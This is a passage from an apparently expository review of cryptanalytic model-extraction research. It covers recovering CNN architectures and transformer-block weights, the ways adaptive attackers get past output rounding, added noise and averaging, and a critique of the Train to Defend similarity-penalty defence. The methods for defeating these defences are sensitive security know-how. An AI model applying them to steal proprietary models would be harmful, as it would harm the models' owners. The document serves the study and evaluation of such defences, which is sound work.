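*Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* uses the same vectors to find the architecture. An ordinary critical point in the example gives a vector such as (2, 5, 0), whose two non-zero entries show that the filter covers two pixels. The next neuron gives (0, 2, 5), which shows that the filter moves one pixel at a time. Vectors from ties show the type of pooling and its window size. In the paper's experiments, the attack recovered the exact convolutional architecture of every tested model, from raw outputs or from labels. It needed only a few more queries than an attack given the architecture in advance. The models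 came from earlier attacks on convolutional networks, except for one that the researchers designed to include a variety of layers. Recovering the weights still depends on those earlier attacks and is subject to their limits on size and precision.

Average pooling is easier to handle because averaging adds no bends. Sun, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks*, extracted networks with average pooling from labels alone. The largest was LeNet-5, a well-known digit classifier with about 60,000 weights. Because the same filter appears at many positions, they grouped measurements by filter, which helped make the attack up to about 600 times faster. The worst relative error was 2^−17.75 (about 5 × 10⁻⁶). Wei, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Feedforward Networks*, extended label-only extraction to recurrent networks, which process a sequence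 one item at a time.

### Attention and whole transformer blocks

A transformer, the usual design for language models, is a stack of blocks. In each block, attention computes a weighted average of information from the tokens, with weights given by a softmax of scores. A feed-forward network then processes the result. The block also rescales its values and adds each part's input to its output, so an outsider never sees the output of attention or the feed-forward network separately.

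*Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (Zheng, Chen and Dong, 3 December 2026) shows how to separate the parts of a transformer block. The attacker first sends a sequence whose final token is a list of zeros. Every attention score for that token is then zero, so the softmax weights all tokens equally and attention becomes a plain average. By varying the number of copies of another token, the attacker learns the combined effect of all the attention heads, each of which computes a separate average. The attacker then recovers the feed-forward network and the individual heads, and finally adjusts all the recovered values together to match the block's outputs.

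Many feed-forward networks use a gated unit, SwiGLU, which computes SiLU(p) · q from two linear functions of the input, p and q. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* describes how opposite inputs resolve the sign ambiguity. Reversing the input reverses both p and q. By the identity above, the two outputs add up to

SiLU(p) · q − SiLU(−p) · q = p · q.

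This sum changes sign if the attacker has p the wrong way round. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) instead recovers weight directions from the curvature of feed-forward layers.

Zheng and colleagues tested artificial blocks with up to 1,049,088 parameters. At that size, they needed only 0.26 to 0.47 queries per parameter, but each answer contained 256 numbers. The relative error in the copy's output was at most 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ in 64-bit arithmetic and 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ in 32-bit. In the two common 16-bit formats, it was about 0.1% and 0.8%.

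The attacker in these experiments can send any list of real numbers in place of a token and read the block's output directly, whereas a customer of a language model must choose tokens from a fixed vocabulary and sees only the output after many blocks. The target also had no positional encoding, the signal that most transformers use to represent the order of the tokens. Zheng and colleagues describe a separate attack from November 2026 on several blocks at once, but its targets were small artificial models computed in 128-bit arithmetic, and it required the final output at every token position. The 2024 attack on OpenAI's models obtained much less, but it worked through an interface that customers used.

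| Barrier | Attack | Network tested | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Liu and colleagues | Eight hidden layers of 8 neurons | Raw 64-bit outputs, known architecture |
| Wide layers | Zhang and colleagues | Eight networks with widening layers | Numerical outputs, with fixed-point wraparound for smooth activations |
| PReLU | Chen and colleagues | 784-210-210-1 for the signs | Raw outputs, with earlier layers known |
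| Average pooling | Sun and colleagues | LeNet-5 | Labels only |
| Max-pooling and unknown architecture | *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* | Models from earlier attacks and one varied design | Raw outputs or labels |
| Attention | Zheng and colleagues | One artificial block with 1.05 million parameters | Any input vectors, and the block's own output |

### Low precision and large scale

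Graphics processors commonly run networks in 16-bit arithmetic. In the standard 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers near 8 are 0.0078 apart. A typical wiggle in Foerster and colleagues' attack changes the output by only 10⁻⁹, millions of times less than that spacing, so rounding would usually hide the change. An attacker could take much longer steps, but these would cross other neurons' hyperplanes. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) therefore judged that black-box attacks on ReLU networks did not apply to the larger 16-bit convolutional networks they studied.

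Their own experiments suggest that 16-bit arithmetic makes recovering the exact weights harder than making an equally accurate copy of the network. They simulated an attacker who measures a chip's power use without any noise, which gives far more information than queries do. Even 150,000 measurements did not recover every weight of an eight-layer photograph classifier exactly, because rounding often makes two neighbouring weight values produce the same result. But 5,000 were enough for a copy as accurate as the original. A copy of an 11-layer network that matched its accuracy took 20,000 measurements, while 200,000 were not enough for ResNet-18, a deeper and widely used image classifier. These figures cannot be converted into numbers of queries.

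Zheng and colleagues' results suggest the same for a single transformer block. Nobody appears to have extracted a many-layered classifier from outputs computed in ordinary 16-bit floating-point arithmetic, where errors in one layer would affect the next.

Extraction at larger scales is also untested. The largest block that Zheng and colleagues extracted has about one seven-thousandth as many parameters as a seven-billion-parameter language model. Width can sometimes help the attacker. When Liu and colleagues examined the fourth layer of a network with 16 hidden layers of 256 neurons each, only 3 of their 189 candidate neurons were false, because wide layers make accidental matches rare. But comparing critical points took much longer, and they name the computation needed to attack wide networks as a main limitation.

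Owners have better evidence that a network design is secure when researchers have tried and failed to attack it than when nobody has tried, but neither kind of design has stayed unbroken for long. Canales-Martínez and colleagues ruled out smooth activations in October 2023, and Asselineau and colleagues released their attack 28 months later. Cryptographers trust a cipher only after many analysts have spent years failing to break it, and few people have studied any of these network designs for that long. Zheng and colleagues disclose that generative AI contributed substantially to their paper, so a shortage of expert time may protect untested designs less in future.

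The remaining barriers may be stronger in combination. A commercial image service might run a deep 16-bit convolutional network, accept only ordinary images and return only labels. Each restriction removes something that attackers have used to get around another, such as the precise inputs that label-only attacks need. No published attack has overcome all these restrictions at once, though nobody has proved that such an attack is impossible.

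## Rounding outputs and adding noise, 2020 to 2026

A model's owner can keep giving customers scores but make them less exact, by rounding them or adding a small random error. Few customers need more than three or four digits, while the differential attack uses the ninth or tenth. In two studies from 2026, rounding completely stopped an unchanged attack, but an attacker who adapted by taking larger steps recovered much of what the rounding had hidden. One of the studies found the same for added noise.

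### Perturbations that spoil a substitute's training

Most research on altered outputs concerns a thief who trains a substitute network. The usual training method moves the substitute's logits in the direction y − p, where y is the owner's answer and p is the substitute's probabilities. For example, if the substitute gives three classes the probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the honest answer is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the logits move in the direction (0.2, −0.1, −0.1), towards the first class. If the owner returns (0.45, 0.4, 0.15) instead, the logits move in the direction (−0.05, 0.1, −0.05), which is 120° away from the honest direction. The customer still sees the correct class on top, but training on this answer lowers the probability that the substitute gives that class.

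In prediction poisoning, a method by Orekondy and colleagues, the owner alters each answer to make this angle as large as possible. In gradient redirection, the owner pushes the substitute in a direction of the owner's choosing. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *QUEEN*, try to reverse the thief's training steps, but only once the queries look dangerous. They judge a query by how close it lies to the centre of its class in the network's internal features, because examples near the centre trained better classifiers in a preliminary experiment. If d is the query's distance from the centre and d̄ the average distance for that class, the sensitivity of the query is

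½ erfc((d − d̄) / d̄).

This value is 0.92 at the centre, 0.5 at the average distance and 0.002 at three times the average distance. The owner also tracks how much of each class's sensitive region the queries have covered. The owner only blurs the answers until coverage passes a threshold, then alters them so that training on them makes the thief's substitute network worse. The owner cannot see the substitute, so the method estimates its answers by averaging those of a random selection of "shadow" networks, which the owner has trained on parts of the original data.

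Chen and colleagues considered attackers who know about the defence, but these attackers try to reconstruct the unperturbed probabilities and then train on them. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* notes that researchers typically test output perturbations against learning-based extraction. Nobody appears to have tested prediction poisoning, gradient redirection or QUEEN against an attacker who computes the weights.

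A cryptanalytic attacker does no training before recovering the weights, so the owner has no training steps to reverse. The altered answers could still disrupt the attack by hiding the differences of a billionth that it relies on, but ordinary noise would do the same. QUEEN's stronger response might also be slow to start, since random inputs probably lie far from the centre of every class and would do little to trigger it.

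### Why rounding stops the standard attack

The two-neuron network from the worked example of the differential attack shows what rounding does:

f(x₁, x₂) = 2 · max(0, 3x₁ − x₂) − max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ + 1).

At the critical point (1, 3) the output is −8. Steps of 0.0001 to either side in the x₁ direction give −7.9995 and −7.9999, so the attacker calculates that the slope jumps by 6. If the oracle rounds its answers to two decimal places, all three outputs become −8.00 and the jump appears to be zero.

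The attacker can get the slope back by measuring it over a longer distance. Suppose the oracle rounds to the nearest multiple of s. Each answer is then wrong by at most s/2, and the difference between two answers by at most s. To find a slope, the attacker subtracts the answer at x − R from the answer at x + R and divides by 2R. The error in the slope is therefore at most

s / (2R).

With s = 0.01 and R = 0.0001, the error in the measured slope can be as large as 50, ten times the slope of 5 on the neuron's active side. With R = 0.5, it is at most 0.01. The slope is constant within a linear region, so the attacker can widen the window without adding error until it reaches another neuron's critical hyperplane, beyond which the measurement mixes two different slopes.

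Noman and colleagues built an attack on this principle for a cryptography course at MIT. Their program widens each window, multiplying R by four each time, until the output changes by at least 64 rounding steps. This limits the relative error in the slope to 1/64. The program also compares the output at the middle of the window with the average of the outputs at the two ends. If they differ too much, the function must bend inside the window, and the program halves R.

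At the point (2, 3), the output is −3.0 and the true slope in the x₁ direction is 5. The oracle rounds to one decimal place.

| R | Answer at left end | Answer at right end | Rounding steps spanned | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −3.5 | −2.5 | 10 | Widens the window |
| 0.4 | −5.0 | −1.0 | 40 | Widens the window |
| 1.6 | −7.4 | 5.0 | 124 | Rejects it, because the ends average −1.2 and the middle is −3.0 |
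| 0.8 | −7.0 | 1.0 | 80 | Accepts it and calculates 8.0 / 1.6 = 5 |

The check for bends lets the middle differ from the average by up to a tenth of the steps spanned, so a window with R = 1.2 would pass even though it crosses the first neuron's critical hyperplane and gives a slope of 4.5. A stricter check would reject more good windows. Canales-Martínez and colleagues had already faced this conflict in 64-bit arithmetic, where limited precision forced them to take steps large enough to switch other neurons by accident.

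The rest of the attack resembles the original, apart from the search for the signs. The program tries sign combinations for each half of the neurons separately, then joins the best ones. This is faster than trying every combination for all the neurons together, but the work still grows exponentially. Each half has about a million combinations when there are 40 neurons and 2⁶⁴ when there are 128.

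### The MIT experiments

Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja kept the network in 64-bit arithmetic and rounded only its final output. Their "N-bit" rounding uses a step of s = 2^(1−N), which is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for 32 bits, 3 × 10⁻⁵ for 16 bits and 0.008 for 8 bits. They first ran the 2020 attack on three architectures (20-10-1, 40-20-1 and 10-15-15-1), each trained three times from different random starts. The attack succeeded in eight of the nine runs without extra rounding and in none at 32 bits or fewer.

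Rounding to 32 bits changed the output by an average of one part in ten billion. This is about a million times larger than the noise of 64-bit arithmetic, although the researchers describe it as below that noise. No customer would notice the change, so the defence seemed to have no drawback.

The adapted attack removed most of this protection. The table gives the number of successful runs on the two architectures with one hidden layer.

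| Network | Parameters | 32, 24 and 20 bits | 18 bits | 16 bits | 14 bits or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-10-1 | 221 | 3 of 3 at each | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 40-20-1 | 841 | 3 of 3 at each | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Noman and colleagues counted an extraction as successful if the copy's relative error, the average size of its error divided by the average size of the true output, was below 0.5. A copy that returned zero for every input would score 1, and one that always returned half the correct answer would score 0.5. The best copies at 32 bits had a relative error of about 0.0001.

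Larger networks were harder to extract. On an 80-40-1 network with about 3,300 parameters, trained only once, the relative error was 0.12 at 32 bits, 0.35 at 18 bits and 0.68 at 16 bits. The attack used 7.7 million queries at 32 bits and 12.2 million at 18 bits. In 2020, Carlini and colleagues had extracted a slightly larger network, 80-40-20-1, with about 370,000 queries and almost no error. Rounding to 32 bits therefore still made this attacker send about 20 times as many queries for a much worse copy. An attacker with 7.7 million answers might also be able to train an equally good substitute for such a small network, but the experiment did not compare the two methods.

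Noman and colleagues also tested weight quantisation, in which the owner rounds the stored weights instead of the outputs, as companies often do to save memory. The quantised network computes a slightly different piecewise linear function, but the oracle still returns its outputs at full precision. The attacker then recovers the rounded weights, which are the ones in use. The 2020 attack remained almost perfect with 16-bit weights and broke only at 8 bits. Noman and colleagues did not redesign the attack for coarse weights, so its failure at 8 bits is weak evidence of protection. Coarse weights might even help an attacker who knows which values they can take, because a rough estimate would then be enough to identify the exact weight.

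### How coarse the rounding must be

The study concludes that an owner facing an adaptive attacker should round to 16 bits or fewer, which lowers accuracy by an average of five parts per million, and it describes 8-bit rounding as safe. Some of its results contradict this. The attack succeeded on one of the three 40-20-1 networks at 16 bits. In a preliminary test on a 10-15-15-1 network, it also succeeded at 8 bits, with a relative error of 0.114, and failed only at 4 bits.

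That test covered only one trained network, but it shows that 8-bit rounding is not always safe by the study's own measure of success. The error was nearly the same at 32 bits (0.117) and 16 bits (0.122), so most of it must have come from something other than rounding. The attack's last step fits the output layer to the oracle's answers, which can partly make up for wrong weights in the hidden layers. A low error therefore does not prove that the attacker found the right hidden weights.

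Noman and colleagues attribute the limit near 16 bits to geometry, arguing that a window wide enough to span the required number of rounding steps usually crosses another neuron's critical hyperplane. A rough calculation casts doubt on this. Their accuracy figures imply that a typical output was about 1.5, or 50,000 rounding steps at 16 bits. A straight line through the input space of the 20-10-1 network crosses at most ten critical hyperplanes, so the output along it has at most eleven straight pieces. Many of these pieces should span hundreds or thousands of rounding steps, and the program needs only 64.

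The limit may instead come from the program's stopping rule. At 32 bits, even a short window spans far more than 64 steps, so the slopes are very accurate. At 16 bits, the program stops widening the window as soon as it spans 64 steps, even if a longer one would fit, which leaves an error of up to 1.6% in the slope. When the attacker subtracts two such slopes to isolate a neuron with a small effect, the errors can be larger than the effect.

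An attacker could also avoid the s / (2R) limit by searching for the inputs at which the rounded output changes. Near (2, 3) in the example, the unrounded output along the x₁ direction is 5x₁ − 13. With rounding to one decimal place, the output changes from −3.0 to −2.9 at x₁ = 2.01 and from −2.9 to −2.8 at x₁ = 2.03. By repeatedly halving an interval, the attacker can locate both changes to ten decimal places with a few dozen queries. The unrounded output rises by exactly 0.1 between them, so the slope is 0.1 / 0.02 = 5. The attacker needs extra queries because of the rounding but loses almost no accuracy.

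This method needs inputs that the attacker can vary very finely, and a linear region wide enough to contain two changes in the rounded output. Noman and colleagues did not try it. If the rounding is too coarse for a region to contain two changes, an attacker can still treat the answers on either side of one change as two hard labels and use a label-only attack. Rounding would probably work better on a service that accepts only whole-number pixel values, because the attacker could not locate the changes precisely.

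### Rounding inside the network

In the MIT experiments, only the final output was inexact. A network that computes in 32-bit or 16-bit arithmetic also rounds at every intermediate step, which produces less regular errors. Abad and colleagues tested wider windows under these conditions, on networks with 784 inputs and a single hidden layer of 8 or 32 neurons. They gave every method the same estimated critical point and measured only how well each method recovered the neuron that switches there.

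Their program doubles the window separately in each direction and stops when the slope at the end seems to have changed. In 64-bit arithmetic, none of the 14,400 windows that the program accepted reached another linear region. In 32-bit arithmetic, 55% of accepted windows reached one on networks with random weights and 44% on networks trained to recognise digits, because the program could not distinguish a real change in slope from rounding error. At this precision, widening the window made the results worse. On the digit networks, the largest error in a neuron's normalised weights and bias was typically 0.049 with wide windows and 0.0008 with short, fixed ones.

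Combining all the network's outputs helped the attack more. On digit networks in 32-bit arithmetic, it made the error in a neuron's direction about 18 times smaller than using a single output did, without any extra queries. The attack still failed in 16-bit arithmetic, where only 1% to 2% of the attempted crossings were usable and the typical largest error on digit networks was at least 0.2 with every method.

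Zheng and colleagues were much more successful in 16-bit arithmetic when they extracted a single transformer block. At the start of one of its later stages, their attack measures the oracle's noise by sending 16 queries whose answers it can already predict. It then tolerates discrepancies up to ten times the size it observed. The final adjustment of all the recovered values also averages out many rounding errors. The copy's errors were about 0.1% and 0.8%, which are roughly the gaps between neighbouring numbers in the two 16-bit formats, so the copy was about as accurate as the oracle's answers.

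Their attacker had advantages that Abad and colleagues' did not, including 256 numbers in every answer. Zheng and colleagues also warn that an attacker's high-precision arithmetic cannot restore information that the oracle has rounded away. They cite a recent analysis of how small rounding errors can grow during extraction. But low precision does not always favour the owner. Zhang and colleagues found that values that wrap around in fixed-point systems create visible jumps.

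### Rounding and noise against a curvature attack

Munawar Hasan and Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) test added noise most directly, in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*. The networks they attack use the smooth activations GELU and SiLU, so the attacker measures how the output curves instead of looking for sharp bends.

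A neuron's curvature reveals its weights because it follows a fixed pattern, made of the products of each pair of weights. For the weights (3, −1), the products are

9, −3, −3, 1,

and for (1, 2) they are

1, 2, 2, 4.

Each output of the network mixes these patterns differently, because each neuron connects to each output with a different strength. The attacker collects several mixtures and searches for a set of weight directions that can explain all of them. This gives each neuron's direction, but not its sign or the size of its weights.

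Hasan and Vassilev attacked one feed-forward network, with 64 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and 64 outputs, inside a small image transformer. The attacker can send any list of numbers directly to this network and read its complete output. A company might expose such an interface if it split a model between several machines, but an ordinary customer would not have access to it.

To measure curvature in one direction, the attacker uses three answers:

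[g(x + h) − 2g(x) + g(x − h)] / h².

The full set of measurements takes 8,193 queries around one point. With exact answers and h = 0.01, the recovered directions matched the true ones with an average score of about 0.92, where 1 means perfect agreement. When Hasan and Vassilev rounded each output to four decimal places, the score fell to 0.3255. When they instead added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001, it fell to 0.3295. By a rough calculation, random guesses would score about 0.3, so the attack did little better than guessing.

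The attacker recovered by increasing the step h:

| Step h | Score with rounding | Score with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.3255 | 0.3295 |
| 0.05 | 0.3875 | 0.3348 |
| 0.10 | 0.6901 | 0.4034 |
| 0.20 | 0.9135 | 0.7513 |
| 0.30 | 0.9188 | 0.9081 |

A wider step helps so much because the formula divides by h². Rounding to four decimals makes each answer wrong by up to 0.00005, and because the middle answer counts twice, the numerator can be wrong by up to 0.0002. With h = 0.01, the attacker divides this by 0.0001, so the curvature can be wrong by up to 2. With h = 0.3, the attacker divides by 0.09, so the error is at most about 0.002. Making the step 30 times as wide therefore makes the maximum error 900 times smaller. The noise required a wider step than the rounding did because its typical error was about three and a half times as large.

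The attacker can't increase the step h indefinitely, because the curvature changes from place to place. SiLU has a curvature of exactly 0.5 at zero, and the formula gives approximately 0.5 − h²/24. At h = 0.3 this is 0.496, an error of less than 1%. At h = 0.01, by contrast, the rounding error could be four times as large as the curvature.

Hasan and Vassilev express this trade-off as a bound on the total error, which has the form

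C · h² + τ / h²,

where τ is proportional to the error in the answers and C depends on how quickly the curvature changes. The sum is smallest when h is the fourth root of τ/C, and its value there is 2√(Cτ). If the owner makes the noise 100 times larger, the attacker can choose a step about three times as wide, and the smallest possible value of the bound grows only tenfold. The owner's customers receive all of the extra noise, while the attacker's measurements suffer only its square root.

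An attacker who does not know the noise level can try several steps and keep the one whose measurements fit together best. In both tests, the step with the best fit also gave the most accurate directions. Trying all five steps would take about 41,000 queries.

These results come from one GELU network and one random start for the attack. Hasan and Vassilev tested only one level of rounding and one level of noise, and they say that stronger perturbations might still prevent extraction. When the outputs were perturbed, they measured only the directions of the first layer's weights, so the experiment does not show that the attacker could have finished copying the network.

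### Averaging away the noise

Random noise has a weakness that ordinary rounding lacks. An attacker can repeat a query and average the answers. If the noise has an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ, and is independent each time, the average of n answers has a typical error of

σ / √n.

Sending four times as many queries therefore halves the error. To match the wider step's 900-fold reduction by averaging alone, an attacker would have to send every query 810,000 times. It makes more sense to widen the step as far as possible first and then use averaging to reduce the remaining error.

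Stochastic rounding is also a form of noise. The oracle picks one of the two nearest rounded values at random, and the closer one is more likely. If the true output is −7.97 and the oracle rounds to one decimal place, it returns −8.0 in 70% of cases and −7.9 in 30%. These average to −7.97, so averaging repeated queries reveals the digits the rounding was supposed to hide. About 2,100 repeats would reduce the typical error to 0.001. Noman and colleagues expected stochastic rounding to slow their attack without preventing it, but they did not test this. They made a similar point about changing the size of the rounding step at random for each query.

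The owner can defeat simple averaging by fixing the noise for each input, as Boyle and colleagues did for language models. But if a tiny change to the input produces fresh noise, the attacker can average over many almost identical inputs, whose true outputs are also almost identical. If the noise instead stays the same or changes smoothly between neighbouring inputs, it mostly cancels when the attacker compares the slopes on the two sides of a critical point. Hasan and Vassilev's bound also covers noise fixed for each input, as long as its size is limited, so an attacker can widen the step even where averaging is impossible. Restricting the inputs would again help the owner, because neighbouring pixel values may be too far apart for the attacker to average over.

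Whether a service rounds raw outputs or probabilities may also matter. Both studies perturbed raw outputs, but many services return probabilities. In a network with two classes, a small error in the probability p becomes an error about 1 / (p(1 − p)) times as large in the logit. With rounding to four decimal places, the logit is accurate to about 0.0002 when p is 0.5, but only to about 0.05 when p is 0.999. The service would report 1.0000 for every logit of 10 or more, since a logit of 10 already corresponds to a probability of about 0.99995. This rounding removes nothing of value to the customer, but it lets an attacker measure slopes accurately only where the probability is far from 0 and 1. No published experiment has measured how much harder this makes extraction.

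## Training neurons to resemble one another, 2025 and 2026

Ashley Kurian and Aydin Aysu of North Carolina State University proposed a defence that changes the network itself, whereas rounding and noise change the answers that customers receive. Their method, Train to Defend, trains the neurons in a layer to have similar weights so that an attacker cannot tell them apart. They presented it at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2025, and it stopped the existing attack on every network they tried. In November 2026, Wu and colleagues changed one step of that attack and recovered the protected weights of six digit-recognition networks. They also found that the defence had worked for a different reason from the one Kurian and Aysu gave.

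### A penalty on differences

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how wrong the predictions are. Kurian and Aysu add a second term:

loss = prediction error + λ · (sum of squared differences between neurons' weights).

The number λ sets how much similarity matters relative to accuracy. Two neurons with weights (3, −1) and (1, 2), for example, add (3 − 1)² + (−1 − 2)² = 13 to the sum. The printed formula compares each neuron only with the next one in its layer, which makes 7 comparisons for 8 neurons, but the text describes comparing all 28 pairs. If the full penalty lowers accuracy too much, the owner can apply it to a random half of the pairs. In the paper's worked example, the penalty covers the weights but not the biases. The penalty applies only during training, so it does not slow the finished network.

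Kurian and Aysu suggest protecting only the first hidden layer, which limits the effect on accuracy. An attacker must recover the first layer before the second, so protecting the first also helps protect the later layers. If the attacker does recover it, however, the later layers have no protection of their own.

Chabanne and colleagues proposed parasitic layers as a defence against cryptanalytic extraction in 2020, but did not test them against an extraction attack. In NC State's press release, *Researchers Unveil First-Ever Defense Against Cryptanalytic Attacks on AI*, Kurian nonetheless said that until then there had been no way to defend against these attacks.

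The penalty depends on the size of the weights as well as their direction, so training can remove much of it by shrinking the first layer, which makes no difference to an attacker. For example, dividing the weights (3, −1) and (1, 2) and their biases by ten reduces the squared difference from 13 to 0.13. Multiplying the outgoing weights by ten then keeps the network's function the same, by the rescaling rule that Abad and colleagues also describe.

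Some of the evidence for the defence is hard to interpret. In one protected network, the first-layer weights lay between −0.2 and 0.2, compared with −2.5 and 2.5 in the ordinary version. Kurian and Aysu take the narrower range as a sign that the neurons had become more alike, but simply shrinking the weights would also have narrowed it. A penalty on the angle between weight vectors would not have this problem.

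### Results against the unchanged attack

Kurian and Aysu took 13 network configurations from *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, seven trained on handwritten digits and six on random data. All had 784 inputs and one output. They retrained each network with the penalty and ran the attack from the same paper, which knows the architecture and reads raw outputs. It failed on all 13 within the 48-hour limit. These are the results for the digit networks:

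| Network | Accuracy before | Change in accuracy | λ | Attack time without the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-8-8-1 | 70.34% | −0.32% | 10^−9 | 14 minutes |
| 784-16-16-1 | 74.40% | +0.74% | 10^−9 | 23 minutes |
| 784-32-32-1 | 86.37% | +0.83% | 10^−7 | 48 minutes |
| 784-64-64-1, first training run | 91.48% | −0.31% | 10^−6 | 1 hour 37 minutes |
| 784-64-64-1, second training run | 91.41% | −0.37% | 10^−6 | 1 hour 49 minutes |
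| Three hidden layers of 16 | 84.93% | +0.43% | 10^−9 | 46 minutes |
| Eight hidden layers of 16 | 88.67% | −0.92% | 10^−9 | 3 hours 8 minutes |

The networks trained on random data had no meaningful accuracy to lose. For the largest of these, with 64 or 128 neurons per layer, Kurian and Aysu set λ to 0.1, 100,000 times the highest value they used for digits.

The attack times in the last column probably cover only the first layer. Kurian and Aysu list 6,280 parameters for the 784-8-8-1 network, which is the number in its first layer (784 × 8 + 8), while the whole network has 6,361. Their other parameter counts follow the same pattern. This matters most for the network with eight hidden layers. According to the press release, an attacker could extract the test networks' parameters in under four hours, but the attack Kurian and Aysu used had never extracted this network. *Beyond Slow Signs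 in High-fidelity Model Extraction* reports that 36 hours were not enough for the network's fourth or eighth layer, even without a defence.

### Why similar neurons were supposed to stop the attack

The differential attack can isolate a neuron only if no other neuron switches within the same small step. Kurian and Aysu reasoned that neurons with similar weights would always switch together, so the attacker would recover only mixtures of their weights.

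They illustrate this with two identical neurons, but the attacker would recover the pair as one neuron with the correct signature and lose nothing.

Neurons that are merely similar could cause more trouble, because a mixture of their weights would match neither of them. Consider the network

f(x₁, x₂) = 2 · max(0, 3x₁ − x₂) + max(0, 3.1x₁ − x₂).

At (1, 3) the first neuron's value is 0 and the second neuron's value is 0.1. The attacker steps 0.01 to either side in the x₁ direction, and the outputs are 0.191 and 0.069, compared with 0.1 in the middle. The jump in slope is

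(0.191 + 0.069 − 2 · 0.1) / 0.01 = 6,

which is the first neuron's weight, 3, times its outgoing weight, 2. The second neuron has stayed active throughout, so it cancels. With a step of 0.05 the outputs are 0.555 and 0, and the formula gives 7.1. This time the second neuron has switched off on one side, and some of its weight has entered the measurement. The attacker can avoid the error simply by taking the shorter step.

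Wu and colleagues give the exact condition. Suppose the attacker stands at a critical point of one first-layer neuron and steps a distance ε to both sides in the direction δ. Another neuron, with weights w and current value z, also switches if and only if

|z| < ε · |w · δ|.

In the example, the second neuron's value is z = 0.1 and w · δ = 3.1, so the neuron switches once the step exceeds about 0.032. Unless z is exactly zero, a short enough step avoids switching it. Similar weights do not by themselves make z small, because z also depends on the biases and on the attacker's position along the critical hyperplane. In this network, the two neurons' critical lines cross at (0, 0), and by (10, 30) the second neuron's value has reached 1.

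Carlini and colleagues had already shown in 2020 that if every other neuron's value is at least a given distance from zero, a step smaller than that distance divided by the sum of the layer's absolute weights cannot change the sign of any of those values. They assumed only that no two neurons were exactly parallel.

Wu and colleagues measured how often protected neurons switch together by running the attack's search on six of the protected digit networks. They tried 1,571 directions around each critical point the search returned and used the true weights to count how many first-layer neurons switched. The last three columns give the number of tests, or probes, in which at least two neurons switched.

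| Network | Probes per step size | Steps of 10^−4.5 or less | Steps of 10^−4 | Steps of 10^−3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-8-8-1 | 116,254 | 0 | 0 | 715 |
| 784-16-16-1 | 293,777 | 0 | 0 | 502 |
| 784-32-32-1 | 301,632 | 0 | 15 | 4,436 |
| 784-64-64-1 | 301,632 | 0 | 0 | 10,385 |
| Three hidden layers of 16 | 301,632 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Eight hidden layers of 16 | 274,925 | 0 | 0 | 138 |

No two neurons switched together with the three shortest steps (10^−5.5, 10^−5 and 10^−4.5). With the longest step, neurons switched together in 3.4% of probes on the worst-affected network. Wu and colleagues did not report the same count for ordinary networks, so it is unclear whether the penalty made joint switching more common. Either way, joint switching was far too rare to explain why the attack failed completely.

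### The bound on the attack's success

Kurian and Aysu also wanted a measure of security that did not depend on an arbitrary time limit. They considered two neurons with weights a₁, …, a_N and b₁, …, b_N. Between the two critical hyperplanes lies a region where one neuron is active and the other is not, and they argue that the attack succeeds when an input falls in it. If every input value lies between L and U, the probability that a random input does so is at most

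P ≤ ½ · (|K₁| + … + |K_(N−1)|) · (U² + L²) / (U − L)²,

where K_i = b_i/b_N − a_i/a_N. For inputs between −128 and 127, the last factor is almost exactly one half. Two neurons with weights (1, 2) and (1.02, 2) have K₁ = 0.51 − 0.50 = 0.01, so the bound is 0.0025, or one input in 400.

To be cautious, Kurian and Aysu apply the bound to the least similar pair of neurons in the first layer. For the digit network with eight hidden layers, they report that the bound fell from 0.74 to 0.0017, a factor of 435.

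The bound applies to inputs picked at random, but attackers in this field choose their inputs. Along the line x₂ = −50, the two neurons in the example switch at x₁ = 100 and at about x₁ = 98. A binary search of the interval from −128 to 127 can separate these points after about seven halvings. If the gap were 435 times narrower, the search would need only about nine more. Making the gap much harder to hit by chance therefore adds very little to the attacker's work.

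The derivation also leaves out the biases. The neurons 3x₁ − x₂ and 3x₁ − x₂ + 1 have identical weights, so K₁ and the bound on the chance of success are both zero. But they switch along separate parallel lines, and an attacker can easily measure each one. The penalty does not pull the biases together, so similarly separated pairs could well arise in a protected network.

The reported value of 0.74 is hard to obtain from the formula. In an ordinary network, the ratios of two unrelated neurons' weights often differ by 1 or more. With 784 inputs there are 783 differences, and if they averaged 1 the bound would be about 196, which is too large to constrain a probability. Kurian and Aysu may have averaged the differences instead of adding them.

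Elsewhere, the paper claims only that the defence makes critical points harder to find in practice, and acknowledges that the attack still takes polynomial time and a polynomial number of queries.

### How the old program confused the neurons

The real obstacle was in the step that sorts measurements by neuron. The program divides each measured weight vector by one of its own entries, which removes the unknown scale, and then compares the vectors entry by entry. For two scaled entries u and v, it calculates

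|u − v| / |u| + |u − v| / |v|

and counts the entries as agreeing if the result is below a small tolerance. In 2020 Carlini and colleagues assigned two vectors to the same neuron if more than log d of their entries agreed, where d is the number of inputs to the whole network. According to Wu and colleagues, the program that Kurian and Aysu used requires at least

max(4, 2 · (log d − 2))

agreeing entries, where d is now the number of entries in each vector. For the first layer of a network with 784 inputs, the second expression is 9.3, so ten are enough. The other 774 can differ by any amount.

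Such a low threshold was reasonable for ordinary networks. Many entries are missing in deeper layers, so the program cannot require complete agreement, and two unrelated neurons are very unlikely to agree closely on even ten ratios by chance. But the threshold relies on an assumption, stated by Carlini and colleagues, that no two neurons share more than a certain number of weights up to a common factor, and training neurons to be similar breaks it.

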